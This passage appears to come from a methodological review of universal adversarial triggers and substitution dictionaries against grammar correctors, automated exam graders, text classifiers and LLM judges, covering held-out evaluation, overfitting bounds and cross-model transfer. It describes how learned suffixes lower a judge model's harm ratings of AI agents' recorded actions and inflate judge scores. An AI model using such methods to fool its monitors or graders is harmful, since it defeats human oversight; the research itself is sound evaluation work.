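The last three replacements hurt the candidate. Over the whole test set, replacing all seven nouns lowered the average from 1.428 corrections to 1.410, which is about 50 fewer corrections out of 3,900. Replacing adjectives lowered it to 1.423, and replacing adverbs raised it to 1.430.

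The effect is small partly because most sentences contain none of the target words. Some target words also depended on the topic. In the faulty training sentences, "show" occurs 1,238 times and "advertisement" 477 times, but only nine test sentences contain "show" and none contain "advertisement". The training and test scripts probably answered different exam questions, so an attacker who picks frequent words from old scripts will partly pick words tied to the old exam topics.

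Raina and Gales used the FCE test set to separate successful replacements from unsuccessful ones, so results on that set are not evidence from held-out inputs. A replacement that did well there by luck would have been counted as successful. The entry for "school", for instance, rests on ten fewer corrections in 15 sentences. The final dictionary had six nouns, four adjectives, two adverbs and three gendered pronouns. Raina and Gales give the total as 14, but these numbers add up to 15.

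Two other collections of learners' writing, BEA and CoNLL, were not used in the learning or the sorting. In the sentences that the dictionary changed, the average number of corrections per sentence fell from 2.665 to 2.512 (5.7%) on BEA and from 2.554 to 2.437 (4.6%) on CoNLL. A candidate would avoid one correction for every six or seven altered sentences on BEA, and one for every eight or nine on CoNLL. Raina and Gales do not say how many sentences the dictionary changed, so the effect on a whole script must be smaller by an unknown amount.

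### Swapping pronouns

The simplest dictionary in the study needs no search. It changes "he" to "she", "his" and "him" to "her", and "Mr" to "Mrs". Raina and Gales also tried the reverse, changing "she" to "he", "her" and "hers" to "his", and "Mrs" to "Mr". The table gives the change in the average number of corrections.

| Test set | Male to female | Female to male |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FCE | −7.2% | +64.3% |
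| BEA | −2.8% | +15.3% |
| CoNLL | −0.5% | +14.8% |

Raina and Gales conclude that the software has a worrying gender bias, since it makes fewer corrections when the pronouns are female. The direction is the same on all three sets, but the large figures have a simpler explanation. English uses "her" in both "her book" and "I met her", and the dictionary turns the second into "I met his", a real mistake that the software should correct.

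On FCE, only 110 sentences contained one of the female words. Corrections to them rose from 0.564 per sentence to 0.927, which is 40 more in total. If 40 of those sentences used "her" as an object, the new mistakes could account for the whole rise. The percentage increase is also large because these sentences had few corrections to begin with. The same increase per sentence would have been 17% for the sentences with male words, which averaged 2.1 corrections.

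The male-to-female swap is a fairer test because it rarely creates a mistake. It would turn "The book is his" into "The book is her", but learners probably use "his" this way much less often than they write sentences like "I met her". The swap has a slight effect on FCE, with six fewer corrections in 40 sentences, and almost none on CoNLL. The swaps therefore give weak evidence that Gramformer treats male and female pronouns differently.

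Counting corrections also can't show whether the software works less well for one group, since some corrections may be unnecessary. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) instead compares corrections with reference answers using F0.5, a score that combines the share of corrections that are right with the share of mistakes found, giving more weight to the first. Three correction systems scored 6.2 to 9.5 points lower on sentences rewritten with singular "they" than on the originals. This is better evidence of bias than a count of corrections, though it concerns a different pronoun.

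### Added phrases do much more

In *Grammatical Error Correction Systems for Automated Assessment*, the same research group (Raina, Lu and Gales, 2022) also attacked Gramformer by adding a fixed phrase to the end of every sentence. They learned the phrase by greedy search on the FCE training sentences. Adding four words after a full stop increased the number of sentences that Gramformer did not correct by almost 40% on FCE and by more than 100% on BEA and CoNLL.

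An added phrase leaves the candidate's own words as they were, so the mistakes in them are still there. This makes the result easier to interpret than the dictionary's. Raina, Lu and Gales removed the phrase from the output and compared the remaining corrections on FCE with the reference answers:

| Input | Share of corrections that are right | Share of mistakes found | F0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
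| Original | 51.6% | 43.7% | 49.8 |
| With four-word phrase | 51.3% | 30.7% | 45.2 |

These figures imply that Gramformer made about 29% fewer corrections to the candidates' own words. Replacing seven nouns reduced corrections by 1.3% on the same test set. About half of the corrections that the phrase suppressed were not in the reference answers, so the phrase also prevented many needless corrections. In one example, Gramformer changed "not suitable to wear a jean" to "not fashionable to wear jeans". With one stray word added after the sentence, it still corrected "a jean" but did not change "suitable".

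The full stop matters because the model was trained on few inputs with more than one sentence. Its roughly 3 million training examples contain 1.79 million commas but only 214,000 full stops that don't end the input. Phrases added after a comma or colon, or with no punctuation, worked less well. Colons are even rarer than these full stops, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Raina, Lu and Gales point out that in more than half of the examples with colons, the colon introduces a list, which may have taught the model one fixed pattern.

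The two papers report the same three accuracy scores for Gramformer, but with those for BEA and CoNLL swapped. One paper must have the labels wrong, and the dictionary's results for the two sets may be swapped as well. The main finding would still hold, because the dictionary reduced corrections on both sets.

In spoken exams, an added phrase can raise the mark directly. Raina, Gales and Knill (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks On Spoken Language Assessment Systems*, attacked a neural grader that scores a transcript of the candidate's answer from 0 to 6. To shorten the search, they used a simpler grader, called a surrogate, to pick the 100 most promising words in the vocabulary, then ran the greedy search on the real grader with only those words. Finding a six-word phrase with 200 speakers this way takes at most 120,000 runs of the real grader, about a thousandth of the estimate for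 the seven nouns.

The phrase was tested on 202 other speakers, whose answers averaged 79 words. Adding six words raised the average score from 3.49 to 4.33, and adding 20 raised it to about 5.7. Random words had no such effect. The six-word phrase reduced the share of scores within half a grade of the human examiners' scores from 59.9% to 27.2%. The phrase was less effective at the beginning of an answer (an average of 4.08) or in the middle (4.13). On other kinds of question, the gains were about half as large.

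A real candidate would gain less. The exam has five sections and averages their scores, so a rise of 0.84 in one section adds only 0.17 to the final score. Each section has its own grader, and the researchers expected an attacker to need a separate phrase for each one. The researchers also added the words to transcripts, whereas a candidate would have to say them to a speech recogniser that got about one word in five wrong.

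An older type of grader was much less vulnerable. It scores expert-chosen features of the text, and the same six words raised its average score by 0.14. A phrase learned for that grader raised the average by 0.39.

### Word replacements against classifiers

Fixed replacements are not always as weak as they were against grammar correction. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, learned much larger sets of replacements for classifiers of news stories and film reviews. Each rule replaces a word w with a synonym ŵ of the same part of speech, but only in texts with a particular correct label y.

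To rank the rules, they averaged the scores of six models. Write g_z(x) for the average score of label z on text x, and x̂ for the text after the replacement. The priority of a rule is the average, over the training texts with label y that contain w, of

$$\big[g_y(x) - g_y(\hat{x})\big] + \sum_{z \neq y}\big[g_z(\hat{x}) - g_z(x)\big].$$

A rule ranks highly if it lowers the score of the correct label and raises the scores of the others. To attack a new text, the program applies the rules that fit in order of rank, changing at most 30% of the words. It never queries the target. The last column in this table gives the success rate of an older attack that searches separately for each text, using about 176 queries per news story and 98 per review.

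| Texts | Targets | Fixed rules, no queries | Rules from word counts alone | Separate search for each text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | All 63 models | 69.0% | 39.6% | 69.1% |
| News | BERT and related models | 33.0% | 19.7% | 33.2% |
| Film reviews | All 63 models | 87.7% | 79.0% | 92.0% |
| Film reviews | BERT and related models | 58.3% | 45.1% | 78.5% |

On news stories, the fixed rules did as well as the separate searches. The rules in the fourth column came from counting how often each word appears with each label, without running any model, and they were nearly as effective on film reviews. Yuan and colleagues repeated the process for natural language inference and tested the rules on three models that had not been used to find them. Success rates were 68% to 74%, close to those of an attack that used about 24 queries per text.

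These attackers had far more freedom than Raina and Gales. They could change 12 words in a 40-word news story, whereas a sentence in a learner's essay may contain one or two words that the dictionary replaces. They also used different rules for different labels, which suits someone who knows the correct label of their own text but is less universal than one dictionary for all texts. The synonyms can also change the meaning. One rule for positive film reviews replaces "average" with "mediocre", and one altered news story refers to "Chairman Bush".

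An attacker can also build a dictionary from the results of ordinary attacks. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) did this to try to change a model's explanation, meaning the words it marks as important, while leaving its prediction the same. They split a test set in half and attacked each text in one half separately. They recorded the most common replacement for each word, such as "decent" for "good", and sorted the list by how often the attacks had replaced that word. For a text in the other half, the program works down the list until it reaches a limit on the share of words changed. The list disturbed the explanations more than random synonyms did, again without any queries during the attack. Ivankay and colleagues call the method "semi-universal" because the changes depend on which listed words a text contains.

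A more recent attack keeps the new word fixed and lets the replaced word vary. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this attack on models that match pictures with captions. The attacker hides each word of a training caption in turn and measures how far the model's representation moves. The attacker then shortlists the most influential words in each caption, adds up their influence over the training set, and chooses the highest-ranking ones as universal replacements. One of these replaces a word in every new caption. This avoids the main limit of a dictionary, since every caption has a word to replace. In one version, the attacker picks the word to replace at random, which requires no access to a model. In the other, the attacker replaces the most important word, which has to be identified for each new caption.

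## How should success on unseen inputs be measured?

A search keeps the trigger that scored best, and the best score is partly luck. Suppose an attacker runs the same search from 20 random starting points, and each of the 20 resulting triggers has a true success rate of 40%. If the attacker tests each trigger on 100 new texts, the measured rates will have a standard deviation of about five percentage points, and the highest will average about 49%. On another 100 new texts, the trigger with that highest rate will average only 40%.

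### Separate inputs for learning, choosing and reporting

A sound test therefore uses different inputs at each stage:

1. Learn triggers of several lengths, from several starting points, on the attack training set.
2. Compare them on a second set, and choose one.
3. Apply the chosen trigger to a third set, once, and report the result.
4. Apply the same trigger to another dataset without searching again.

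Few of the studies described so far include step 2. Raina and Gales came close when they sorted their dictionary's entries on one collection of exam scripts and tested the result on two others. Raina and colleagues, who attacked LLM judges, reported results for every phrase length on the same test texts. One word raised the average continuity score of dialogue responses to 4.85, but four words raised it only to 4.32. An attacker who assumed that longer phrases work better would therefore have lost about half a point. Choosing the length from these results would have required new dialogues to measure the attack fairly.

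Those continuity figures may also belong to a different judge, because the paper prints the same numbers for FlanT5-xl and GPT-3.5. The average for each of the six systems that wrote the responses is, to two decimals, a multiple of 1/48, as it would be if the judge gave whole-number scores on 48 test dialogues. The numbers are probably GPT-3.5's, since it gave whole-number scores and FlanT5-xl did not.

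The search and test sets should not share sources, because two summaries of one passage, or two clauses from one contract, have much in common. Raina and colleagues split their data by passage. Their phrase for comparisons of overall quality also performed similarly on summaries from systems other than the two used in the search. The judge preferred the attacked summary 50.0% of the time when both summaries came from those two systems and 51.3% when neither did.

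Success on unseen inputs can also depend heavily on the number of training inputs, so that number is worth varying in step 1. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017), an image attack fooled a classifier on 17.1% of unseen images when it was learned from 50 images, and on 80.2% when it was learned from a fifth of the training set.

### Measures that can disagree

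For a classifier, the accuracy drop is the accuracy without the perturbation minus the accuracy with it. The attack success rate is the share of eligible inputs on which the perturbation causes the error the attacker wants. Researchers usually count an input as eligible only if the model classifies it correctly without the perturbation. The fooling rate is defined as it is for images, as the share of all inputs whose predicted label changes.

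The three can diverge widely, as in this invented example. A spam filter sorts 200 emails, and an attacker tries two triggers on every email.

| Correct label | Filter's label without a trigger | Emails | Labelled "ordinary" with trigger A | Labelled "ordinary" with trigger B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam | Spam | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Spam | Ordinary | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 80 | 80 | 40 |
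| Ordinary | Spam | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Trigger A makes the filter collapse to a single label, while trigger B causes errors in both directions.

| Measure | Trigger A | Trigger B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy drop (from 85%) | 35 points | 35 points |
| Fooling rate | 55% | 35% |
| Success rate, any error | 53% | 41% |
| Success rate, spam passed as ordinary | 100% | 33% |
| Success rate, ordinary email marked as spam | 0% | 50% |

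Both triggers lower accuracy by the same amount, but a spammer would much prefer trigger A. Accuracy also depends on the mix of labels. If only 10% of the emails were spam, trigger A would raise the filter's accuracy from 81% to 90% while letting all the spam through. Reporting results separately for each correct label reveals this kind of failure.

The success rate and the accuracy drop cannot always be converted into each other. If an attacker alters only the emails that the filter classifies correctly, the remaining accuracy is the original accuracy times one minus the success rate. For trigger A, this gives 85% × 47%, or 40%. The actual accuracy is 50% because the attacker adds a universal trigger to every email, including those the filter had misclassified, and this corrects 20 of the filter's mistakes.

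Attacks on LLM judges need other measures, such as the change in score and the average rank. The change in score is the average score with the adversarial phrase minus the average without it. To find the average rank, Raina and colleagues attack one text at a time, rank it among the unaltered texts for the same context, and average the ranks over all texts and contexts. With N texts per context, a phrase that has no effect gives an average rank of (N + 1)/2.

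Rank depends on how close the competitors' scores are, so a small gain in score can greatly improve rank. The phrase aimed at consistency raised the score by only 0.47 points, less than half the gain of the phrase aimed at overall quality, but it improved the average rank from 8.50 to 1.71, not far from the other phrase's 1.03. Rank cannot improve beyond 1, and the score cannot exceed the top of the scale, so either measure may fail to show differences between strong attacks.

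### Controls and what they rule out

The simplest control is to run the unaltered inputs again, which shows how many errors occur without an attack. This matters most when the model's answers vary between identical requests. Liu and colleagues attacked only documents to which Jev had given the correct answer with a probability of at least 80%. Some might have passed the threshold by chance, but Jev's answer did not flip for any of the 264 held-out documents when the researchers queried them again without a suffix.

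Replacing the trigger with random words of the same length, in the same position, shows how much damage any odd addition does. One random phrase is not enough, since a few will be harmful by chance. A stricter comparison, used by Arockiaraj and colleagues, tries many random phrases on the training set and keeps the most harmful one, because the attacker's trigger was also selected for the damage it does.

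A neutral sentence tests whether readable text or a change of layout is enough to disturb the model. Liu and colleagues used a neutral note to rule this out for Jev. In another test, Jev rated how harmful an AI agent's recorded actions were, and they learned one short text for each of two benchmarks to lower these ratings. The learned text lowered the rating by more than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 4, for all 30 held-out records of each benchmark, while neutral filler of the same length did so for at most two.

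If a trigger contains the answer the attacker wants, that answer must also be tested alone as a control, as Wallace and colleagues showed with a bare date for "when" questions. Similarly, if the search starts from handwritten text, that text needs to be tested unchanged. On emails, Liu and colleagues' starting text flipped 2 of 30 held-out decisions without any search, and the suffix they developed from it flipped 14.

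### How far a trigger can overfit

Because text is discrete, the number of possible triggers is finite, and this limits how misleading the training results can be. Write q(d) for the true success rate of trigger d, meaning the probability that it works on a new input, and q̂(d) for its success rate on n training inputs. Suppose the attacker fixes d in advance and the inputs are independent draws from one source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, then gives

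$$P\big(\hat q(d) - q(d) \ge t\big) \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

But an attacker who searches does not fix d in advance. With V words and L positions there are V^L possible triggers, and the search may land on any of them. The union bound says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. The chance that any trigger looks better than it is by t or more is therefore at most V^L e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to p and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − p, every trigger satisfies

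$$\hat q(d) - q(d) < \sqrt{\frac{L\ln V + \ln(1/p)}{2n}}.$$

The limit holds for gradient, greedy and evolutionary searches alike, because it covers every trigger they could return. These are its values for p = 0.05:

| Trigger | Training inputs | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed in advance | 1,000 | 0.04 |
| Three words from 30,000 | 1,000 | 0.13 |
| Four words from 20,000 | 40 | 0.73 |
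| Twenty words from 110 | 10 | 2.2 |

In the second row, a trigger that works on 90% of the training inputs must work on at least 77% of new ones. In the third, which resembles Raina and colleagues' search, that minimum falls to 17%. The last row, which resembles Liu and colleagues' search, gives no guarantee, since two success rates can never differ by more than 1. For judges' scores from 1 to 5, the limit must also be multiplied by 4, the width of the scale.

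A trigger can have a large limit without having overfitted. Liu and colleagues' suffixes worked about as well on new documents as on the ten used to find them, but showing this required a held-out test. Such a test also needs far fewer inputs. To keep the gap below 0.05 for a three-word trigger drawn from a 30,000-word vocabulary, the formula requires about 6,800 training inputs, compared with about 600 held-out inputs if the trigger is fixed before the test.

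*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same union bound to prompts meant to help a model, in this case CLIP, which matches images with text. The researchers searched greedily for a short description of each category in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The training error was 2.3% and the test error 2.8%, while the upper bound on test error was 12.8%. With only 20 images per category, the bound was 167.5%.

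A tighter limit is possible if some phrases are more plausible than others before the search begins. Each phrase d then gets its own share P(d) of p instead of an equal one, with the shares adding up to 1. By the same argument, ln(1/P(d)) replaces L ln V, so a phrase with a large share has a smaller possible gap. Akinwande and colleagues use a related result from PAC-Bayes theory and take P(d) from a language model, which lowered their two limits to 6.3% and 63.4%. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, also told the language model what the prompt was for. With 150 to 300 examples of a hate-speech task, they obtained a limit of 46.8% for a prompt whose test error was 11.2%.

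This refinement helps plain instructions such as "Is this hate speech?" much more than it helps triggers. A language model may assign each word of a gibberish trigger a lower probability than a random draw from the vocabulary would, which makes the limit looser than the union bound.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on the gap between success on training examples and success on unseen inputs, for any prompt of up to L tokens. For a three-token prompt, a 30,000-token vocabulary and 1,000 training examples, the bound is 0.54, four times the simple union bound. The paper also has a more informative result in the other direction. It constructs a transformer and a data source for which there is almost always a long prompt that works on the training examples and on almost nothing else. With a 30,000-token vocabulary and 40 training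 examples, a 17-token prompt is enough for a gap of at least 0.9, with 90% probability. So no theorem that covers all models can guarantee input transfer for long triggers learned on a few texts.

Real models may be far from this worst case. When Akinwande and colleagues gave random labels to some of their training images, the greedy search failed to find prompts that fit those labels, and training and test accuracy fell together.

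### Confidence intervals for a held-out result

Suppose a trigger works on k of m held-out inputs. If m is large and the rate is not close to 0 or 1, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\frac{k}{m} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{(k/m)(1-k/m)}{m}}.$$

Liu and colleagues' nine suffixes flipped 114 of 264 documents, for which this gives 43% ± 6 points. They report the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval, 37–49%, which is the same after rounding. Its lower end is the success rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of at least as many successes as the number observed, and its upper end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of at most that many.

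The exact and approximate intervals differ for small samples. On one of the agent benchmarks, Liu and colleagues' text made Jev classify 9 of 30 unsafe records as safe. The exact interval is 15–49% and the approximate one is 14–46%. If there are no successes, the approximate interval has zero width, but the exact upper limit for m inputs is 1 − 0.025^(1/m), or 12% for 30 inputs.

An accuracy drop comes from the same inputs measured twice, so its interval depends on how many labels changed in each direction. If b answers became wrong and c became right, the drop is (b − c)/m, and its standard error is

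$$\frac{1}{m}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{m}}.$$

In the spam example, the drop is 35 ± 9 points for trigger A and 35 ± 7 points for trigger B. The estimate for A is less certain because A also corrected 20 mistakes.

An interval covers only the kind of variation that the test sampled. The interval of 37–49% applies to new documents from the same nine collections, attacked with the same nine suffixes. Success rates for single collections ranged from 10% to 67%. If the nine collections were a random sample of all those an attacker might face, the interval for the average rate would be about 27–60%. The 37–49% interval also doesn't account for the possibility that another run of the search might find better or worse suffixes.

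Liu and colleagues queried each held-out document ten times. Repeated queries of the same document aren't independent, so counting them as 2,640 separate trials would make the confidence interval too narrow, at 41–45%. They also tried ordinary prompt injections, such as an instruction to answer "no", and none changed a correct decision in 10,240 paired tests. Three of the five experiments in that total used the same 40 emails, so the result is weaker evidence than the number of tests suggests. The suffixes also show that resistance to handwritten attacks doesn't reliably predict resistance to attacks found by search.

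When a model's answers vary across repeated queries, whether an attack counts as successful can depend on the counting rule. Suppose each query about a document has a 30% chance of flipping the answer. In ten queries, the chance of at least one flip is 97%, but the chance of six or more is only 5%. Averaging over queries suits an attacker who gets one attempt, while counting any flip as a success suits one who can resubmit. Liu and colleagues' majority rule is stricter than either for a document like this.

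### Does the correct label survive?

All these measures assume that the original label is still correct after the change. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, argue that an attack on text succeeds only if it fools the model and meets stated constraints. These may concern meaning, grammar, the number of changed characters, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. They examined two attacks that choose which words to replace with synonyms separately for each text. Readers rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the changed text kept its meaning. The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed.

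They then tightened one attack's rules on similarity and grammar until readers did agree, on average. Its success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15% across five datasets. Differences in these rules also distort comparisons between search methods. The greedy attack had appeared stronger than an evolutionary one, mostly because the two attacks allowed different changes. Under identical rules, the evolutionary search succeeded more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% with loose rules and by 12.0% to 10.6% with strict ones.

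An added trigger need only preserve a text's correct label, not its meaning as a synonym swap is meant to, so researchers should ask readers to label the altered texts. If a trigger changes a model's label to the attacker's on 80 of 100 eligible texts, and readers also give the attacker's label to 16 of those 80, only the other 64 are clear errors. Readers should label the unaltered texts too, because they will disagree with some of the original labels even without a trigger. In some tasks, the added text can hardly affect the correct label. For example, a note added later to the record of an agent's actions doesn't change whether those actions were unsafe.

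### When a held-out result does not apply

Averaging only over altered texts can exaggerate the practical effect of a substitution dictionary. If the dictionary changes a quarter of the sentences in a script and removes 6% of the corrections in those sentences, the whole script loses only about 1.5% of its corrections, assuming that all sentences have similar numbers of mistakes. Researchers should therefore also report the share of sentences altered, which Raina and Gales left out.

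An attacker may also use the target model to choose between triggers learned on another model. Wallace and colleagues' success rate of 72% on "why" questions came from a trigger they had shortened while querying the target, so it applies to attackers who can query the target first. To measure success without such access, researchers must fix the trigger before they send the target anything.

Hoeffding's inequality and the intervals above also require future inputs to come from the same source as the test inputs. Suppose a trigger works on 80% of short emails and 20% of long ones. It succeeds on 50% of a test set with equal numbers of each. If 90% of later emails are long, it succeeds on 26% of them overall, which could be far outside a narrow confidence interval. Reporting separate results for short and long emails would let a reader recalculate the average for a different mix.

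Liu and colleagues cut full scientific papers and court decisions to 12,000 characters and kept only documents that Jev classified correctly and confidently. The success rates they report apply to documents prepared this way, and may be higher or lower for full-length documents or those that Jev classifies less confidently.

Texts that are new to the attacker may not be new to the model. Akinwande and colleagues warn that their limits may not hold if CLIP was trained on the same images later used in the prompt search. Similarly, a language model might be unusually confident about texts it was trained on, so a trigger could work better or worse on them than on texts written afterwards. Testing on recent texts reduces this risk, but if the developer updates the model, the result applies only to the old version.

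## Does a perturbation learned on one model or task work on others?

Some perturbations work almost as well on the target as on the surrogate they were learned on. Others stop working, and a few have the opposite effect from the one the attacker intended.

Learning on several surrogates at once makes the perturbation less dependent on any one of them. With M surrogates f₁, …, f_M and N training inputs, the attacker minimises the average loss over both:

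$$\min_{d}\ \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Loss}\big(\tilde{y},\, f_m(x_i \oplus d)\big).$$

Suppose word A lowers the loss by 2.0 on the first surrogate and leaves the second unchanged, while word B lowers it by 0.9 on the first and 1.3 on the second. An attacker with only the first surrogate picks A, but one with both picks B, which is weaker on the first model but more likely to work on a third.

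In the gradient search, the attacker averages the surrogates' gradients before ranking the candidate words. This makes sense only if the models share their embeddings. Wallace and colleagues could do it because their two inference models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention, both use GloVe, a public table of word vectors. If the models share a vocabulary but have different embeddings, the attacker can instead average the predicted change in loss for each word. If the models split text into different tokens, they have no common list of candidates to rank. Searches without gradients avoid this problem because the attacker can try the same text on any model.

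### Inference and reading comprehension

Wallace and colleagues tested their one-word triggers on a third inference model that they had left out of the search, a version of Decomposable Attention with ELMo embeddings. Averaged over the five best words for each label, its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 0.6% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, from 85.2% to 65.8% where it contradicts the first, and from 83.0% to 19.0% where it does neither. These drops are within about one percentage point of those for the GloVe version of the same model, which was used in the search.

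This is a fairly easy test of model transfer. The held-out model had the same architecture as one of the surrogates and trained on the same sentence pairs, so it could have learned the same patterns. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that all the models they attacked for a given task shared a training set, and they leave triggers that work across datasets to future research.

Results varied much more on reading comprehension. Wallace and colleagues learned triggers using either one BiDAF model or two BiDAF models trained from different random starting weights. They then tested the triggers on QANet, which has a different architecture, and on two BiDAF variants, one with ELMo embeddings and one that reads words character by character. The table shows how often each model returned exactly the attacker's false answer.

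| Question type | Surrogates | BiDAF | QANet | ELMo version | Character version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why | One or two (same trigger) | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Who | One | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| Who | Two | 34.4% | 28.9% | 7.3% | 33.5% |
| When | One | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| When | Two | 39.4% | 25.1% | 24.8% | 18.4% |
| Where | One | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |
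| Where | Two | 42.9% | 14.4% | 30.7% | 8.4% |

Both searches found the same trigger for "why" questions. On the remaining question types, adding the second surrogate raised the average success rate on the three other models from 15% to 21% but lowered it on BiDAF from 46% to 39%, the same trade-off as in the invented example. Two of the nine transfer rates fell despite the higher average. Both surrogates were copies of one architecture, and more varied surrogates might have helped more.

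Even the higher transfer rates need to be compared with a control in which the date appears without the trigger words. BiDAF itself returned the date for 28.6% of "when" questions in that condition. If the other models behave similarly, the trigger words may contribute little to a rate of 18–31% on those questions.

### Where the 72% comes from

The 72% success rate that Wallace and colleagues give for "why" questions comes from a trigger they shortened while querying the target model, the ELMo version of BiDAF. The original trigger succeeded 49.7% of the time, and deleting tokens such as punctuation raised the rate to 72.9%. The 49.7% rate is the right one for an attacker who can't query the target.

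Shortening the triggers also helped with two of the other question types. Compared with the better of the two original triggers, success on the ELMo version rose from 31% to 43% for "when" questions and from 31% to 51% for "where" questions, but only from 7% to 9% for "who" questions. But on BiDAF, deleting any single token made the trigger less effective. The deleted tokens had evidently helped only on BiDAF, so part of each trigger had overfitted to its source model.

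Transfer within a model family worked better in one case. Wallace and colleagues learned their offensive trigger for GPT-2 on the version with 117 million parameters, which then produced explicitly racist text 63% of the time. With the same trigger, the version with 345 million parameters did so 58% of the time.

### Phrases learned on a small judge

Raina and colleagues tested the phrases that raised FlanT5-xl's scores, unchanged, on the larger judges Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. The table gives the average rank of the attacked text, which would be 8.5 for summaries and 3.5 for dialogue responses if the phrase had no effect.

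| Quality assessed | Judge | One word | Two words | Three words | Four words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, overall | Llama2 | 8.31 | 3.36 | 3.52 | 2.30 |
| Summaries, overall | Mistral | 8.41 | 12.38 | 12.83 | 10.46 |
| Summaries, overall | GPT-3.5 | 8.32 | 10.47 | 10.23 | 9.48 |
| Dialogue, overall | Llama2 | 1.57 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Dialogue, overall | Mistral | 3.11 | 2.98 | 3.11 | 2.98 |
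| Dialogue, overall | GPT-3.5 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.28 | 3.79 |
| Dialogue, continuity | Llama2 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| Dialogue, continuity | Mistral | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| Dialogue, continuity | GPT-3.5 | 1.21 | 1.53 | 1.61 | 1.86 |

The continuity phrases worked on every judge. The four-word phrase for summaries, which had brought nearly every attacked summary to first place on FlanT5-xl, also worked on Llama2. On Mistral and GPT-3.5, summaries did worse with the phrase than without it.

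The highest average score for any phrase was 4.85 out of 5 on GPT-3.5, 4.44 on Llama2 and 3.30 on Mistral, so Raina and colleagues overstate their results when they write that the phrases cause all three judges to return the maximum score whatever the text. Mistral tends to give low scores. It gave the unaltered responses an average of 2.01 for continuity, so 3.30 was still higher than nearly all of their scores.

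Shorter phrases sometimes transferred better. Greedy search keeps the earlier words when it adds a new one, so when a longer phrase does worse, the added words must be the cause. This happened on GPT-3.5 for both continuity and overall dialogue quality. The average score for overall quality rose from 2.57 with no phrase to 3.61 with three words, then fell to 2.36 with four.

Raina and colleagues suggest that the later words overfit to FlanT5-xl. Another possibility is that GPT-3.5, whose scores for summaries agreed with human ratings about twice as well as FlanT5-xl's, penalizes longer gibberish more. Adding random words to the one-word phrase would help to separate these explanations, since random words can't be overfitted to any model. Shorter phrases don't always work better. On Llama2, one word hardly changed the summaries' scores, and four words changed them the most.

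The differences between qualities are harder to explain. Raina and colleagues suggest that judges may be more robust when they assess something general, such as overall quality, and GPT-3.5's results fit that explanation. But consistency with the source is a specific quality, and the attack worked poorly on it with all three judges, never achieving an average rank better than 7.63 out of 16. The attack succeeded on specific qualities only in dialogue, so the kind of text may matter more than the quality being judged. The phrases for attacking comparisons between two texts were already weak on FlanT5-xl and had at most a mild effect on the other models.

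### Suffixes on Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama

Soor and colleagues learned their suffixes on Qwen2-1.5B and tested them on two other small models, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama-1.1B. Each cell below shows the accuracy without a suffix, followed in brackets by the change in percentage points with the four-token suffix.

| Task | Phi-1.5, no worked examples | Phi-1.5, four examples | TinyLlama, no worked examples | TinyLlama, four examples |
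| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 71% (−28.9) | 73% (−23.8) | 45% (−2.3) | 86% (−7.1) |
| RTE (inference) | 57% (−14.1) | 53% (−3.6) | 57% (−9.4) | 52% (−5.2) |
| MRPC (paraphrase detection) | 73% (−45.3) | 69% (0) | 73% (−40.6) | 69% (−38.5) |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 69% (−0.8) | 71% (−7.9) | 49% (−14.1) | 41% (−7.1) |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 48% (−0.8) | 48% (−0.8) | 55% (−3.1) | 48% (−2.8) |

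The biggest drop is 45 points, on a model that wasn't used in the search for the suffix. On Qwen2-1.5B, which was used in the search, the drop on the same task is 28 points. This difference probably doesn't mean that the suffix damages an unfamiliar model more than its source.

Without worked examples, Phi-1.5's accuracy on four of the five tasks fell by exactly the same amount whether the suffix had four, six or ten tokens. This would happen if every suffix made the model give all inputs the same label, because its accuracy would then be the share of inputs with that label. The rounding of the results suggests that the inference test had 128 examples. If so, Phi-1.5 got 73 right before the attack and 55 after it. These add up to 128, as they would if the model switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other. Its accuracies on paraphrase detection, 73% before and 28% after,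 also add up to about 100%. Without a suffix, TinyLlama had the same accuracy as Phi-1.5 on both tasks, as would happen if both models were already giving the same answer to every input.

On film reviews, Phi-1.5's accuracy fell from 71% to 42%, while TinyLlama's went from 45% to 43%. Phi-1.5 seems to have had some real ability at the task without the suffix. Both final accuracies would make sense if the suffix made the two models give every review the same label.

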